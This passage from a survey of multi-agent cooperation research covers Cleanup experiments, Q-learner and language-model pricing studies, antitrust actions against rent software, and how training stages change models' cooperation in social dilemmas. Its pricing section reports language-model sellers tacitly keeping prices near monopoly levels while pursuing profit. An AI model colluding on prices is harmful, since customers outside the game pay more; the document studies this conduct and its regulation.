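Agents could instead reward whoever cleans. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, let each agent reward or punish the others after seeing what they did, and found that this creates a second-order dilemma. An agent that rewards a cleaner reduces its own reward, but everyone eats the resulting apples, so each agent would prefer that another agent reward the cleaner.

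In Cleanup with five agents, some learned to reward cleaners, while others harvested apples without rewarding anyone. The group's total score rose and fell repeatedly. Dong and colleagues stabilised the score by training agents that behaved alike in the game to reward and punish others alike too, a tendency that sociologists call homophily. If most of the harvesters rewarded cleaners, training pushed the rest to do the same. The group then settled into three harvesters that rewarded two cleaners. When Dong and colleagues removed the homophily term in a three-agent version, the rewards that agents gave each other fluctuated widely.

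The homophily term gives agents an objective beyond their own reward. Agents also gave up unusually little to reward others. Giving another agent a reward of 1 reduced the giver's own reward by only 0.1, so the total reward rose each time. Harvesters that had to hand over actual apples would have had a stronger reason to leave the rewarding to others.

Payments can also fail when the size of the rewards changes. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* reports that an earlier system of learned payments produced cooperation in one Prisoner's Dilemma but failed when the payoffs of the same dilemma were rescaled. The paper's method has agents exchange the difference between their rewards. Suppose a donor gives up c = 1 and its partner gains b = 5. If only one agent donates, the exchange swaps their payoffs, so the donor ends up with 5 instead of −1 and the defector with −1 instead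 of 5. Donating is then better whatever the partner does. However, agents have to report their rewards truthfully, and an agent that lied could impose an undeserved penalty. The paper tested the method on a harvest game but not on Cleanup.

### Who does the cleaning

A group can earn a high total return while dividing the work very unequally. Gallego had a language model write one program that controlled all ten agents in a version of Cleanup where each use of the cleaning beam subtracts 1 from the agent's reward. A second model repeatedly revised the first model's instructions and tools. Optimizing for the highest total return led to fixed roles, with some agents always cleaning. Optimizing for the highest return for the worst-off agent usually led to agents taking turns cleaning.

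| Model writing the program | Goal | Group reward per step | Return of the worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total | 3.20 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off agent | 3.16 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total | 3.12 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off agent | 2.57 | 179 |

With Gemini, taking turns left the group almost no worse off. But one program controlled every agent, as in Gallego's work on Gathering, so the result does not show that self-interested agents would take turns.

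Fairness can also make cleaning easier to learn. Xu and colleagues trained seven separate agents to maximise either the sum of everyone's returns or the sum of the logarithms of those returns. The logarithm gives more weight to agents with low returns, because raising a return from 1 to 2 adds as much as raising one from 10 to 20. With the plain sum, the group ate about 40 apples per episode, and only two agents learned to harvest. With the sum of logarithms, the group ate about 120, spread fairly evenly among the agents.

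An agent that maximises the sum has no incentive to free-ride, and 120 apples is better than 40 by its own objective, so the shortfall must have come from learning. Xu and colleagues attribute it to credit assignment, the known difficulty with team rewards. In their experiments, agents did best with a weight of 0.7 on the group objective and worst with no extra weight on their own return. Their episodes lasted only 100 steps, a tenth as long as Gallego's, so these numbers may not hold in longer games.

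*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference* combined concern for the partner's reward with a preference for equal returns. In a two-agent version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs. Together they earned 0.31 per step, compared with 0.12 for selfish pairs and 0.14 for pairs with envy and guilt. In the envy-and-guilt pairs, the free rider mostly evened out the rewards by leaving some apples for its partner, and the pair did not clean more. When the beam always worked, both agents cleaned in only six of ten runs with the combined method.

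Current language models can discover what cleaning does without thousands of episodes, but their teams still divide the work unevenly. In OpenCleanup, from Guo and colleagues, five agents play five trials on the same map, keeping notes between trials, and have to work out which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. Agents learned nearly all of their tool combinations in the first two trials. Claude Opus 5.5 teams improved sharply after the first trial and stayed at that level, but returns for teams of several other models peaked in the second trial and then declined. Over the trials, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning.

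Ignorance of the rules is unlikely to explain those declines, since the agents still had their notes on which tools worked. When Guo and colleagues put five different models in one team, one cooperative agent kept the river clean enough for apples to grow, but lowered its own return by doing so.

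## Pricing algorithms: when cooperation between learners harms customers

In the dilemmas discussed so far, almost everyone who gained or lost from cooperation was a player in the game. Sellers who set prices also affect their customers, who are not players. If two competing sellers cooperate by keeping prices high, their customers pay more.

### Two shops and a hundred customers

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them 2 per unit. Of 100 customers, 60 would pay up to 10 for it and the other 40 would pay up to 6. Each shop charges either 10 or 6. Customers buy one unit from the cheaper shop, or divide evenly between the two if the prices are equal. The table shows the shops' profits, with the row shop's first.

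| | Other charges 10 | Other charges 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 10** | 240, 240 | 0, 400 |
| **Charge 6** | 400, 0 | 200, 200 |

If both shops charge 10, each sells 30 units at a profit of 8 per unit, or 240 in total. If both charge 6, each sells 50 units at a profit of 4 per unit, or 200 in total. Each shop earns more by charging 6 whatever the other does, but both earn less when both charge 6 than when both charge 10. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means charging the high price.

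Repetition can sustain the high price. A shop that undercuts gains 160 now, but if its rival plays grim trigger and charges 6 from then on, the shop earns 200 instead of 240 in every later round. Undercutting doesn't pay if γ × 40/(1 − γ) is more than 160, which happens when γ is above 0.8.

Now count the customers too. A customer's gain is the most they would have paid minus the price.

| | Both charge 6 | Both charge 10 |
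|---|---|---|
| Shops' joint profit | 400 | 480 |
| Customers' gain | 240 | 0 |
| Total | 640 | 480 |

By cooperating, the shops gain 80 and their customers lose 240. The total falls by 160 because 40 people who would have paid 6 for something that costs 2 now go without it.

Cooperation between the shops raises collective welfare if we count only the shops, but lowers it if we also count the customers. The shops' rewards are the same whether or not we count the customers, so methods that teach agents to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, such as opponent shaping or reward exchange, would also teach these shops to keep their prices up.

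### Q-learners as sellers

Computer scientists had already seen Q-learners raise prices in simulated markets, but some of those learners had no memory and gave no weight to future rewards, so they could not have been punishing each other. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) investigated which strategies produced the high prices in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Their experiment started most of the current debate.

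Two independent Q-learners sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each round they choose among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97. The competitive price, which both would charge in the equilibrium of a one-shot game, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is about 1.92. Each learner sees both prices from the previous round, so it has 225 states and 3,375 value estimates, one for each price in each state. It starts with no knowledge of demand and can communicate with its rival only through prices.

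The learners explored in every round at first, then less and less often. Each session ran until neither learner's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for every combination of settings, with γ at 0.95.

On a scale where 0% is the competitive level of profit and 100% is the monopoly level, the algorithms' profits averaged between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule. By the standard formula for this type of demand, customers in this market gain less than half as much at the monopoly price as at the competitive price, and the combined gain of customers and sellers is about 14% lower.

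Calvano and colleagues then tested how the learners would respond to a price cut. They took pairs that had settled, forced one seller to undercut for a single round, and let both continue with their learned strategies. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the first seller's cut. Prices usually returned to the old level within five to seven rounds. The undercutting seller lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

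After a small forced cut, both sellers briefly charged less than the forced price. Calvano and colleagues took this as a sign of punishment, because a system drifting back to its resting point would not be expected to move further away first.

The learners also priced more competitively when theory gave them no reason to cooperate. Without memory, they earned profits only slightly above the competitive level. Profits also fell steadily as γ fell, from over 80% at 0.95 to 16% at 0.35, and up to 12 of those 16 points could come from the limited choice of prices. Below 0.35, profits rose a little. Calvano and colleagues suggest this is because γ also affects how quickly the estimates change. With more sellers, profits dropped from 85% for two to 64% for three and 56% for four.

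### Learned punishment or a failure to explore?

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) sets out the terms used in this debate. Collusion is *genuine* if rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and *spurious* if the algorithms have merely failed to find a profitable way to undercut. Genuine colluders pass the test γΔV > c, where c is the immediate profit a seller forgoes by not undercutting. Spurious colluders fail it but behave as if they had passed.

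Several economists suspect that the collusion is spurious. Abada and Lambin blame imperfect exploration for the high prices. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that short-sighted learners priced competitively if they also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), two identical algorithms that never randomise always try the same price at the same time, so neither can learn what it would earn by undercutting the other. Memoryless Q-learners that explore too little produce a similar artefact in the repeated donation game.

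Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, put the punishment claim through the most thorough test so far. They trained 1,024 pairs in the same market, then switched learning off and examined the strategies. Their pairs also charged high prices, and a one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of them. But other results were hard to reconcile with deterrence:

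- When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, its rival responded with a price cut in 960 of the 1,024 pairs.
- They also matched the sellers with a program that played grim trigger, starting from a cooperative price. Within four rounds, 77% of the sellers had undercut it.
- In 89% of pairs, prices returned to the same place from all 225 states, so a recovery would follow any disturbance.
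- A seller that planned the best possible response to its rival's strategy, instead of a single cut, would have earned 17.5% more on average.

The third result is weaker evidence than it may appear, because win-stay, lose-shift also brings two players back to cooperation from every state, yet it can deter defection. The fourth result is much more damaging because it directly measures whether undercutting would be profitable. In all but one of the pairs, at least one seller could have earned more.

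This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who reported that both sellers were playing a best response in about half of the sessions they examined most closely. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the earlier check covered only single price changes from the usual path, whereas theirs covered whole plans. Training may also matter. When they trained five pairs until their strategies stabilised, as in the original experiment, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to tell what share of fully trained pairs would be in equilibrium.

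Calvano and colleagues defended their interpretation in 2023, citing the punishments and the effect of γ. The punishments now look like weaker evidence, because they deter a simple price cut but not a well-planned one. Calvano and colleagues had already noted that γ also affects learning, which complicates the argument based on its effect.

Conjeaud (2023) replies differently, accepting that exploration matters and studying how much of it firms would choose. If high prices depended on poor exploration, a firm might profit by exploring more and taking advantage of its rival. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* models two firms that each choose an exploration rate for their Q-learner and then collect its long-run profits. In every equilibrium of this model, both firms earn more than they would in the competitive equilibrium. In simulations, the firms tended to explore more than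 was best for their joint profit, so rivalry over exploration reduced collusion but did not end it.

Constant exploration does not always prevent collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites a study in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude, but Meylahn and Schäfer found that cooperation can dominate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma even under constant exploration. They add that the harm to customers depends on both how high prices go and how long they stay high.

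It makes no difference to customers whether sellers keep prices high through threats or by mistake, but it matters for understanding what self-interested agents can learn. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, many of these sellers cooperate because they never learned that defecting is profitable.

### Too slow for a real market?

With typical settings, the learners in the 2020 experiment needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. At one price change every five minutes, that would take about eight years. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before then, and that a firm could train its software in a simulation before using it.

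Training in advance helps sellers less than one might expect, because each pair learns its own way of coordinating. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained sellers new partners, profits fell from 85% to about 20% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. The sellers then recovered much of the loss in under a tenth of the original training time. With learning switched off, profits do not recover. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that new pairs charged prices 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, compared with 67% for the original pairs. Relearning takes tens of thousands of rounds at live prices, which would still take months if prices changed every five minutes.

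Real markets also change more than the simulated one. In the original experiment, a seller that entered and left at random lowered average profits to below 60%, and undercutting was then profitable in a sizeable share of cases. It is also unclear how many firms use anything like Q-learning. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes that most experiments rely on it, although there is no evidence that firms widely use it to set prices.

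### Language models set prices

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed pairs of GPT-4 agents in essentially the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, and could leave notes for its next turn. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the rival being a program.

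Prices rose well above the competitive level within those 300 rounds. They rose further when the instructions simply repeated the profit goal than when the instructions stated that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. In the first case, joint profits came close to the monopoly maximum. The main results also held for GPT-5.2, a much later model.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues replaced some agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war and continued the game. The agents then set substantially higher prices, so trying to avoid a price war was at least part of the cause. The agents also tended to cut their prices after a rival did. Still, an agent may try to avoid a price war that would never happen, or that would cost it less than it gained by undercutting, so the dispute over genuine collusion applies here too.

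Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that language models are trained on textbooks about competition. Agents built on these models therefore do not have to discover the idea of a price war by trial and error. Keppo and colleagues used agents based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to test whether high prices survive when sellers differ. They made agents patient or short-sighted by changing the profit horizon in the prompt.

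| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a smaller model | 21% |
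| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of this fits the theory. A short-sighted seller has more reason to undercut, and a seller that cannot see its rival's prices cannot reliably punish a cut. The jump with three sellers does not fit, although three did take longer to coordinate than two. Mixing a larger and a smaller model made almost no difference, because the larger one led on price and the smaller one followed.

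Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ, whereas Fish and colleagues report that the collusion they found persisted when the pricing agents differed. The table suggests that both can be right, since the effect depends on what differs. Keppo and colleagues also found that agents running on GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. But without legal pressure, a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to give its agents such instructions.

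### What happened when firms adopted pricing software

Pricing software was common long before language models. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. Airlines including Delta have since adopted generative AI tools for pricing.

The best-known field study, by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), covers German petrol stations. According to Keppo and colleagues' summary, profit margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. This is what we would expect if the software softened competition. If it had merely helped each station judge demand better, a station should have gained by adopting it alone. But we cannot tell from this pattern whether the programs punished price cuts, followed each other by fixed rules, or failed to explore.

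Fish and colleagues cite broader evidence from Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang (2026), who found that firms that adopted AI pricing later raised their markups faster than other firms. This is weaker evidence of collusion, since a firm can also raise its markup by learning what its own customers will pay.

### Courts and regulators

Antitrust law mostly targets agreements between competitors. Two programs that separately learn to keep prices high make no agreement, and Meylahn and Schäfer consider this conduct most likely legal under current law.

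The leading American case concerned something else. The US Justice Department alleged that RealPage, whose software recommends rents, used confidential data from competing landlords and included features that limited rent cuts. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to:

- stop using competitors' confidential data when its software sets rents
- train its models only on confidential data at least 12 months old
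- remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices
- accept a court-appointed monitor, for a term that Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025) gives as three years

The court approved the RealPage settlement in May 2026, although the summary of MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) describes the approval as "preliminary".

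Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for the theory behind the case. The result fits the case only loosely, because they reduced one seller's data, while the settlement restricts the data the software can use for every landlord.

New York went further and banned landlords from using software that recommends rents. The ban took effect in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025). RealPage challenged it on free-speech grounds in *RealPage, Inc. v. James*, which Law360 tracks. A federal court has since blocked part of the law, according to PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026).

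Neither the settlement nor the ban on rent software covers separate programs that learn from public prices in other markets. But the Justice Department has signalled that firms cannot simply blame the software. One of its officials, Daniel Glad, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," as quoted by Fish and colleagues.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulation of its market, which they could never do with a human manager. The result would depend on the test. A forced price cut made nearly every pair of Q-learners look like a cartel that punishes cheating, but the same sellers priced almost competitively when paired with unfamiliar rivals. An authority that tested one firm's algorithm without its usual rivals could therefore miss the high prices customers were paying.

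## How further training changes a language model's willingness to donate

The language models that kept prices high had never practised as sellers, so their habits came from training. That training has several stages, and some developers release a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each one. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 checkpoints from seven model families to find out how each stage changes cooperation. The training did not include the study's games, so any change is a side effect of learning something else.

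### Three stages, seven games

A *base* model has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Developers then train it on demonstrations, which are examples of good responses, and finally on preferences or rewards. In that last stage, four of the seven families learned from pairs of answers in which one was marked as better, two learned to score well with a model of human ratings, and DeepSeekMath went through another form of reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues call the final checkpoints "aligned", a term that refers here to the stage of training rather than to how the models behave.

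Copies of one checkpoint played each other for 200 rounds. The prompt set long-run payoff as the goal and gave the chance of another round as 99%, but did not include when the game would stop. The agents saw the previous two rounds in some runs and the previous forty in others. They wrote a short rationale before each choice.

The table shows average cooperation, in per cent, with forty rounds visible. For the Traveler's Dilemma, it shows the average claim on a scale where 0 is the lowest claim allowed and 100 is the highest.

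| Game | Cooperating means | Base | After demonstrations | After last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | Paying c to give b to each of two others | 54 | 14 | 10 |
| Public goods | Contributing to a shared pool | 58 | 38 | 37 |
| Common pool | Extracting less from a shared resource | 65 | 31 | 23 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Paying for something that one payer can supply to all | 76 | 47 | 40 |
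| Assurance | Joining a project that fails if too few join | 87 | 76 | 78 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | Naming a high claim, though the lower claimant gets a bonus | 40 | 67 | 62 |

In the seventh game, Trust, an investor decides whether to invest and two trustees decide whether to return part of the proceeds. The trained models also cooperated less than the base models in this game.

Cooperation fell least in Assurance, where joining is the best choice in a single round if the others join. It fell most in the donation game, where donating always lowers the donor's payoff in that round. Both results could be explained by training that teaches models to respond to the current round's payoffs, but this would not explain the result in the Traveler's Dilemma. There, the trained models made higher claims than the base models did, even though claiming slightly less than the other player earns more in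 a single round.

### When three players can keep donating

Each of the three players starts every round of the donation game with 2 points. A donor gives up c points, and the other two players each gain b. If everyone donates, each player has a net gain of 2b − c points for the round.

Suppose all three play grim trigger. A player that refuses saves c now, since the others have already chosen to donate in this round, and then loses 2b − c in every later round. Donating is at least as good if

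γ(2b − c)/(1 − γ) ≥ c, which simplifies to **γ ≥ c/(2b)**

This is the two-player threshold with the benefits from both partners added together. Liu and colleagues set 2b/c at four values between 1.1 and 2.4. At the two lowest values, b is smaller than c, but a donation still raises the group's total payoff because two players receive the benefit. For an agent that does not otherwise discount, the 99% chance of another round has the same effect as a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

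| 2b/c | Lowest γ that sustains donation | Later loss from refusing once, at γ = 0.99 | Base | After demonstrations | After last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.42 | 139c | 54% | 16% | 12% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 99c | 53% | 13% | 9% |
| 1.4 | 0.71 | 40c | 54% | 14% | 9% |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 9.9c | 54% | 13% | 9% |

The stated chance exceeds the threshold at every setting. Even at the lowest ratio, a player who refuses to donate saves c but later loses almost ten times as much if the others never donate again.

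If the others withhold their donations for only one round, a player who refuses to donate loses γ(2b − c), which is more than the c saved by refusing only at the ratio of 2.4. At 1.1, the others would have to withhold for eleven rounds to make refusing a net loss. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so a low rate of donation does not prove that the agents reasoned badly, but it did leave them worse off as a group. With b = c = 0.6, full cooperation gives each player 2.6 points per round. At the average donation rates for that ratio, base models would get 2.32 each and models from the last stage 2.05, barely more than the 2 they would get if nobody donated.

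### What the 54% is made of

The average for base models hides enormous differences between families. The next table averages over the four ratios, again with forty rounds visible.

| Family | Base | After demonstrations | After last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 99.7% | 10% | 5% |
| DeepSeekMath | 96% | 9% | 4% |
| Llama/Tülu | 89% | 14% | 6% |
| Mistral/Zephyr | 48% | 27% | 15% |
| InternLM2 | 42% | 31% | 35% |
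| OLMo | 2% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Qwen/Nemotron | 0.7% | 4% | 3% |

Three base models nearly always donated, two donated about half the time, and two almost never did. The payoffs had little effect on any of them, so it is doubtful whether "willingness to donate" describes their behavior. The SmolLM2 base model cooperated at least 99% of the time in all five games where every player has the same two options. But in the Traveler's Dilemma, where low claims are uncooperative, it made claims close to the lowest allowed. A habit of picking whichever option comes first could produce both results. If so, the drop from 99.7% to 10% shows that the model began responding to the game rather than that it became less generous.

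Models from all seven families donated at most 35% of the time after either stage of further training. The prompt asked them to pursue long-run payoff, and mutual donation was an equilibrium of the game. Most of the change had occurred by the end of training on demonstrations. However, developers use different demonstrations, and the comparison does not show which of them mattered.

More training does not always make a model less cooperative. Liu and colleagues followed one model family, Nemotron, through four further stages of training. Across six games with forty rounds visible, cooperation fell from 54% in the base model to 39% after training on human preferences, then rose to 56% after reinforcement learning on following instructions. It ended at 54% after training on mathematics and programming.

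### The memory curse

Models also cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. Increasing the number of visible rounds from two to forty lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after training on demonstrations and 11 points after the last training stage. These figures are averages over all the games except the Traveler's Dilemma.

The name for this decline comes from *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study in which seven models played four games for up to 500 rounds, seeing between 0 and 80 past rounds. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time with two past rounds visible and 21% with 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at or above 95%.

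One explanation for why a longer memory makes cooperation harder to sustain is that these agents don't ignore the older rounds, although they could. When only two rounds are visible, two rounds of mutual cooperation remove a defection from view. With forty visible, an agent can hold the same defection against its partner for forty rounds, and if it refuses to cooperate in response, that refusal enters the record too. Grim trigger is fragile among Q-learners for a similar reason.

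The earlier study tested this by having models play the Trust game with eighty rounds visible, but replacing 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, even though the history was as long as before, so the content of the record matters a great deal. The test does not rule out an effect of length, since a long record of cooperative partners is itself a good reason to cooperate.

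Written reasoning also seems to worsen the decline. At eighty rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it gave only its decision and 7% when it reasoned first. This example is extreme because the researchers picked the game with the largest gap for each model, but removing the reasoning generally reduced the decline.

The same study proposes that models stop thinking about the future as the record of past rounds takes up more of the prompt. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on passages of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. At eighty rounds, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in Trust, which was not part of the training. The researchers selected the passages for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. This weakens the evidence, because the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

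CoopShift also tests whether models donate more when they expect the game to continue. Liu and colleagues gave models identical records, then told them either that this was the last round or that there was a 99% chance of another and that they should maximise long-run points. A self-interested agent would never donate in the last round. Averaged over all three stages, the models donated 61% of the time in the last round and 64% when the game was likely to continue. The models trained on demonstrations or in the last stage reacted more than the base models, but only by about 5 percentage points.

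In a related test with the public goods game, showing trained models the past records lowered their contributions by 12 to 16 points, even in the last round, when the records could not affect what a contribution would earn. These models seem to respond far more to how others have behaved than to what they will later gain by donating.

It is less certain whether training worsens the curse, the drop in cooperation when a model sees a longer history. In six of seven model families, both trained stages lost more cooperation than the base model. But some of this difference may again come from base models that picked the same option almost every time, which left them little room to react to their history. Only two base models clearly cooperated less with a longer history. Training increased the decline from 6 points to 20 by the last stage in one, and reduced it from 8 points to 3 in the other.

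The models in CoopShift are also small (1.7 to 8 billion parameters), and some date from 2023. Each model played only with copies of itself, so each stage of training changed both the agent and its partners. A trained model that gives little to its own copies might give more to a generous partner. The 61% in the last-round test suggests this, because many of the records in that test showed partners cooperating, although the models also answered without writing a rationale first.

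### Do reasoning models free-ride?

A related claim is about models trained to reason at length before they answer. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups. Each group had its own pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6, and members of one group could pay to reward or punish each other. The prompt did not give the agents a goal.

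| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Agents giving 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| *Without extended reasoning* | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| *With extended reasoning* | | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
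| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The reasoning models contributed less, but the term "free-riders" in the paper's title describes o1-mini and o1-preview much better than o3-mini, which gave more as its reasoning effort increased. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

The main reply is that such models follow the incentives they face. The best evidence is the gossip experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which most reasoning models donated when a good reputation benefited them and stopped when it did not. Consistent with this, o1-mini wrote that nothing enforced contributions in the group without punishments, so contributing nothing earned the most. With seven members in that group, an agent gets back only 0.23 of each token it contributes. Still, o1-mini's agents averaged 39.8 tokens per round, slightly less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody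 had contributed, while GPT-4o's averaged 48.1.

Results from newer models partly support the reply. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma against scripted partners. The models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. In a game where cooperating always gives the higher payoff, they cooperated every time, whereas older models did so only about 60% of the time.

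But cooperating more earns a higher payoff against an extortionate partner, so a model that treated its partner's strategy as fixed and maximised its own payoff would have cooperated far more than 18% of the time. The models were retaliating, perhaps to make the partner change. They also differed in the last round with a generous partner, when defecting could have no later consequences. GPT-5.2 always defected, Claude 4.6 always cooperated, and Gemini 3 took the partner's reputation into account.

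### Which mechanisms bring cooperation back

By 2026, reasoning no longer separated models that cooperated from models that defected. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four one-shot dilemmas in *CoopEval*, telling each to maximise its own points. All the recent models almost always defected, including two that did not use extended reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

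Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules. They prove that each change below can make full cooperation a subgame-perfect equilibrium, except reputation based only on the partner's own record, for which they prove a weaker result. The third column shows how much of the gap between universal defection and full cooperation the models closed when they played every combination of partners. The last column shows the result after simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

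| Mechanism | How it works | Gap closed | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One round | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | Same partners, 80% chance of another round | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, short record | New partners each round, whose own past moves are visible | 32% | – |
| Reputation, long record | As above, plus the moves of earlier partners | 23% | – |
| Mediator | A third party plays for everyone who delegates | 70% | 100% |
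| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on their moves | 80% | 100% |

Unlike the other two mechanisms, contracts and mediators can support cooperation even if the players never meet again. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. If a contract makes anyone who defects pay the other player 1.5, defecting saves 1 but loses 1.5, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any payment above c, the cost of cooperating, has this effect. A mediator can promise to cooperate if both players delegate to it and to defect if only one does, so neither player gains by refusing to delegate.

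Repetition and reputation may have closed less of the gap because they require an agent to predict what others will do later. Reputation did especially badly. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Extra information about earlier partners, which should help the models tell punishers from free riders, worsened the results.

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round between 70% and 90%. Repetition sustained cooperation equally well across this range, which is consistent with sound reasoning because every chance tested was above the 50% threshold for sustaining cooperation in this Prisoner's Dilemma. Under reputation, however, cooperation tended to rise as the chance of another round fell, a pattern that no calculation of future reward would produce.

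### Contributing whatever the risk

Some current models have the opposite problem and contribute when they gain nothing by it. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost their remaining units with probability p. With an equal split, each player contributes 20 and keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Reaching the target is therefore best for the group only when p is above one half.

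Huynh and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with each model playing with copies of itself. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, even though a player lost every unit it gave. When asked separately, several models correctly identified the higher-earning strategy at a given risk, but they continued to contribute as before.

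These results seem to conflict with CoopEval's, but the prompts differed. CoopEval told each model to maximise its own points. The standard prompt here gave no goal, said that the group "must" reach the target, and hinted twice at an equal split. Neutral wording made little difference. When the prompt instead said that only the player's own cash mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk. However, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at low risk to giving its full share at high risk. The instruction changed how much the other models gave, but it did not make them respond to the level of risk.

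When every agent in a group always contributes its fair share, the result can look like successful cooperation. In mixed groups where the other agents contributed exactly their fair share, a single agent that stopped contributing in the last round often caused the group to miss the target.

Selection did not reliably help either. Within any one group, whoever contributes least earns most, because all six members face the same risk. When Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents that copied higher earners, the model that contributed least took over and groups missed the target more often. In a population of thirty that mixed at random, a model that contributed exactly its share did best at moderate and high risk, because its groups reached the target more often and it could therefore earn more than the low contributors.

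## AI agents for different users sharing one budget

In the games where language models chose whether to donate, the rewards were points. In practice, agents increasingly work for different people who share something real, such as a computing budget or a calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated four such workplaces. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent worked for everyone.

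### One agent for everyone, or one each

The study's main comparison is between three arrangements:

- **Coordinator:** a single agent receives every user's request and does all the work.
- **Talking team:** each user has an agent, and the agents can message each other.
- **Silent team:** each user has an agent, and the agents cannot message each other.

A coordinator is a single agent that reads all the users' requests and is instructed to do its best for everyone, while each agent in a team starts with one user's request. If a team does worse than a coordinator, its agents may have had conflicting goals, or they may have had compatible goals but failed to organise themselves.

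### A hundred million tokens for one night

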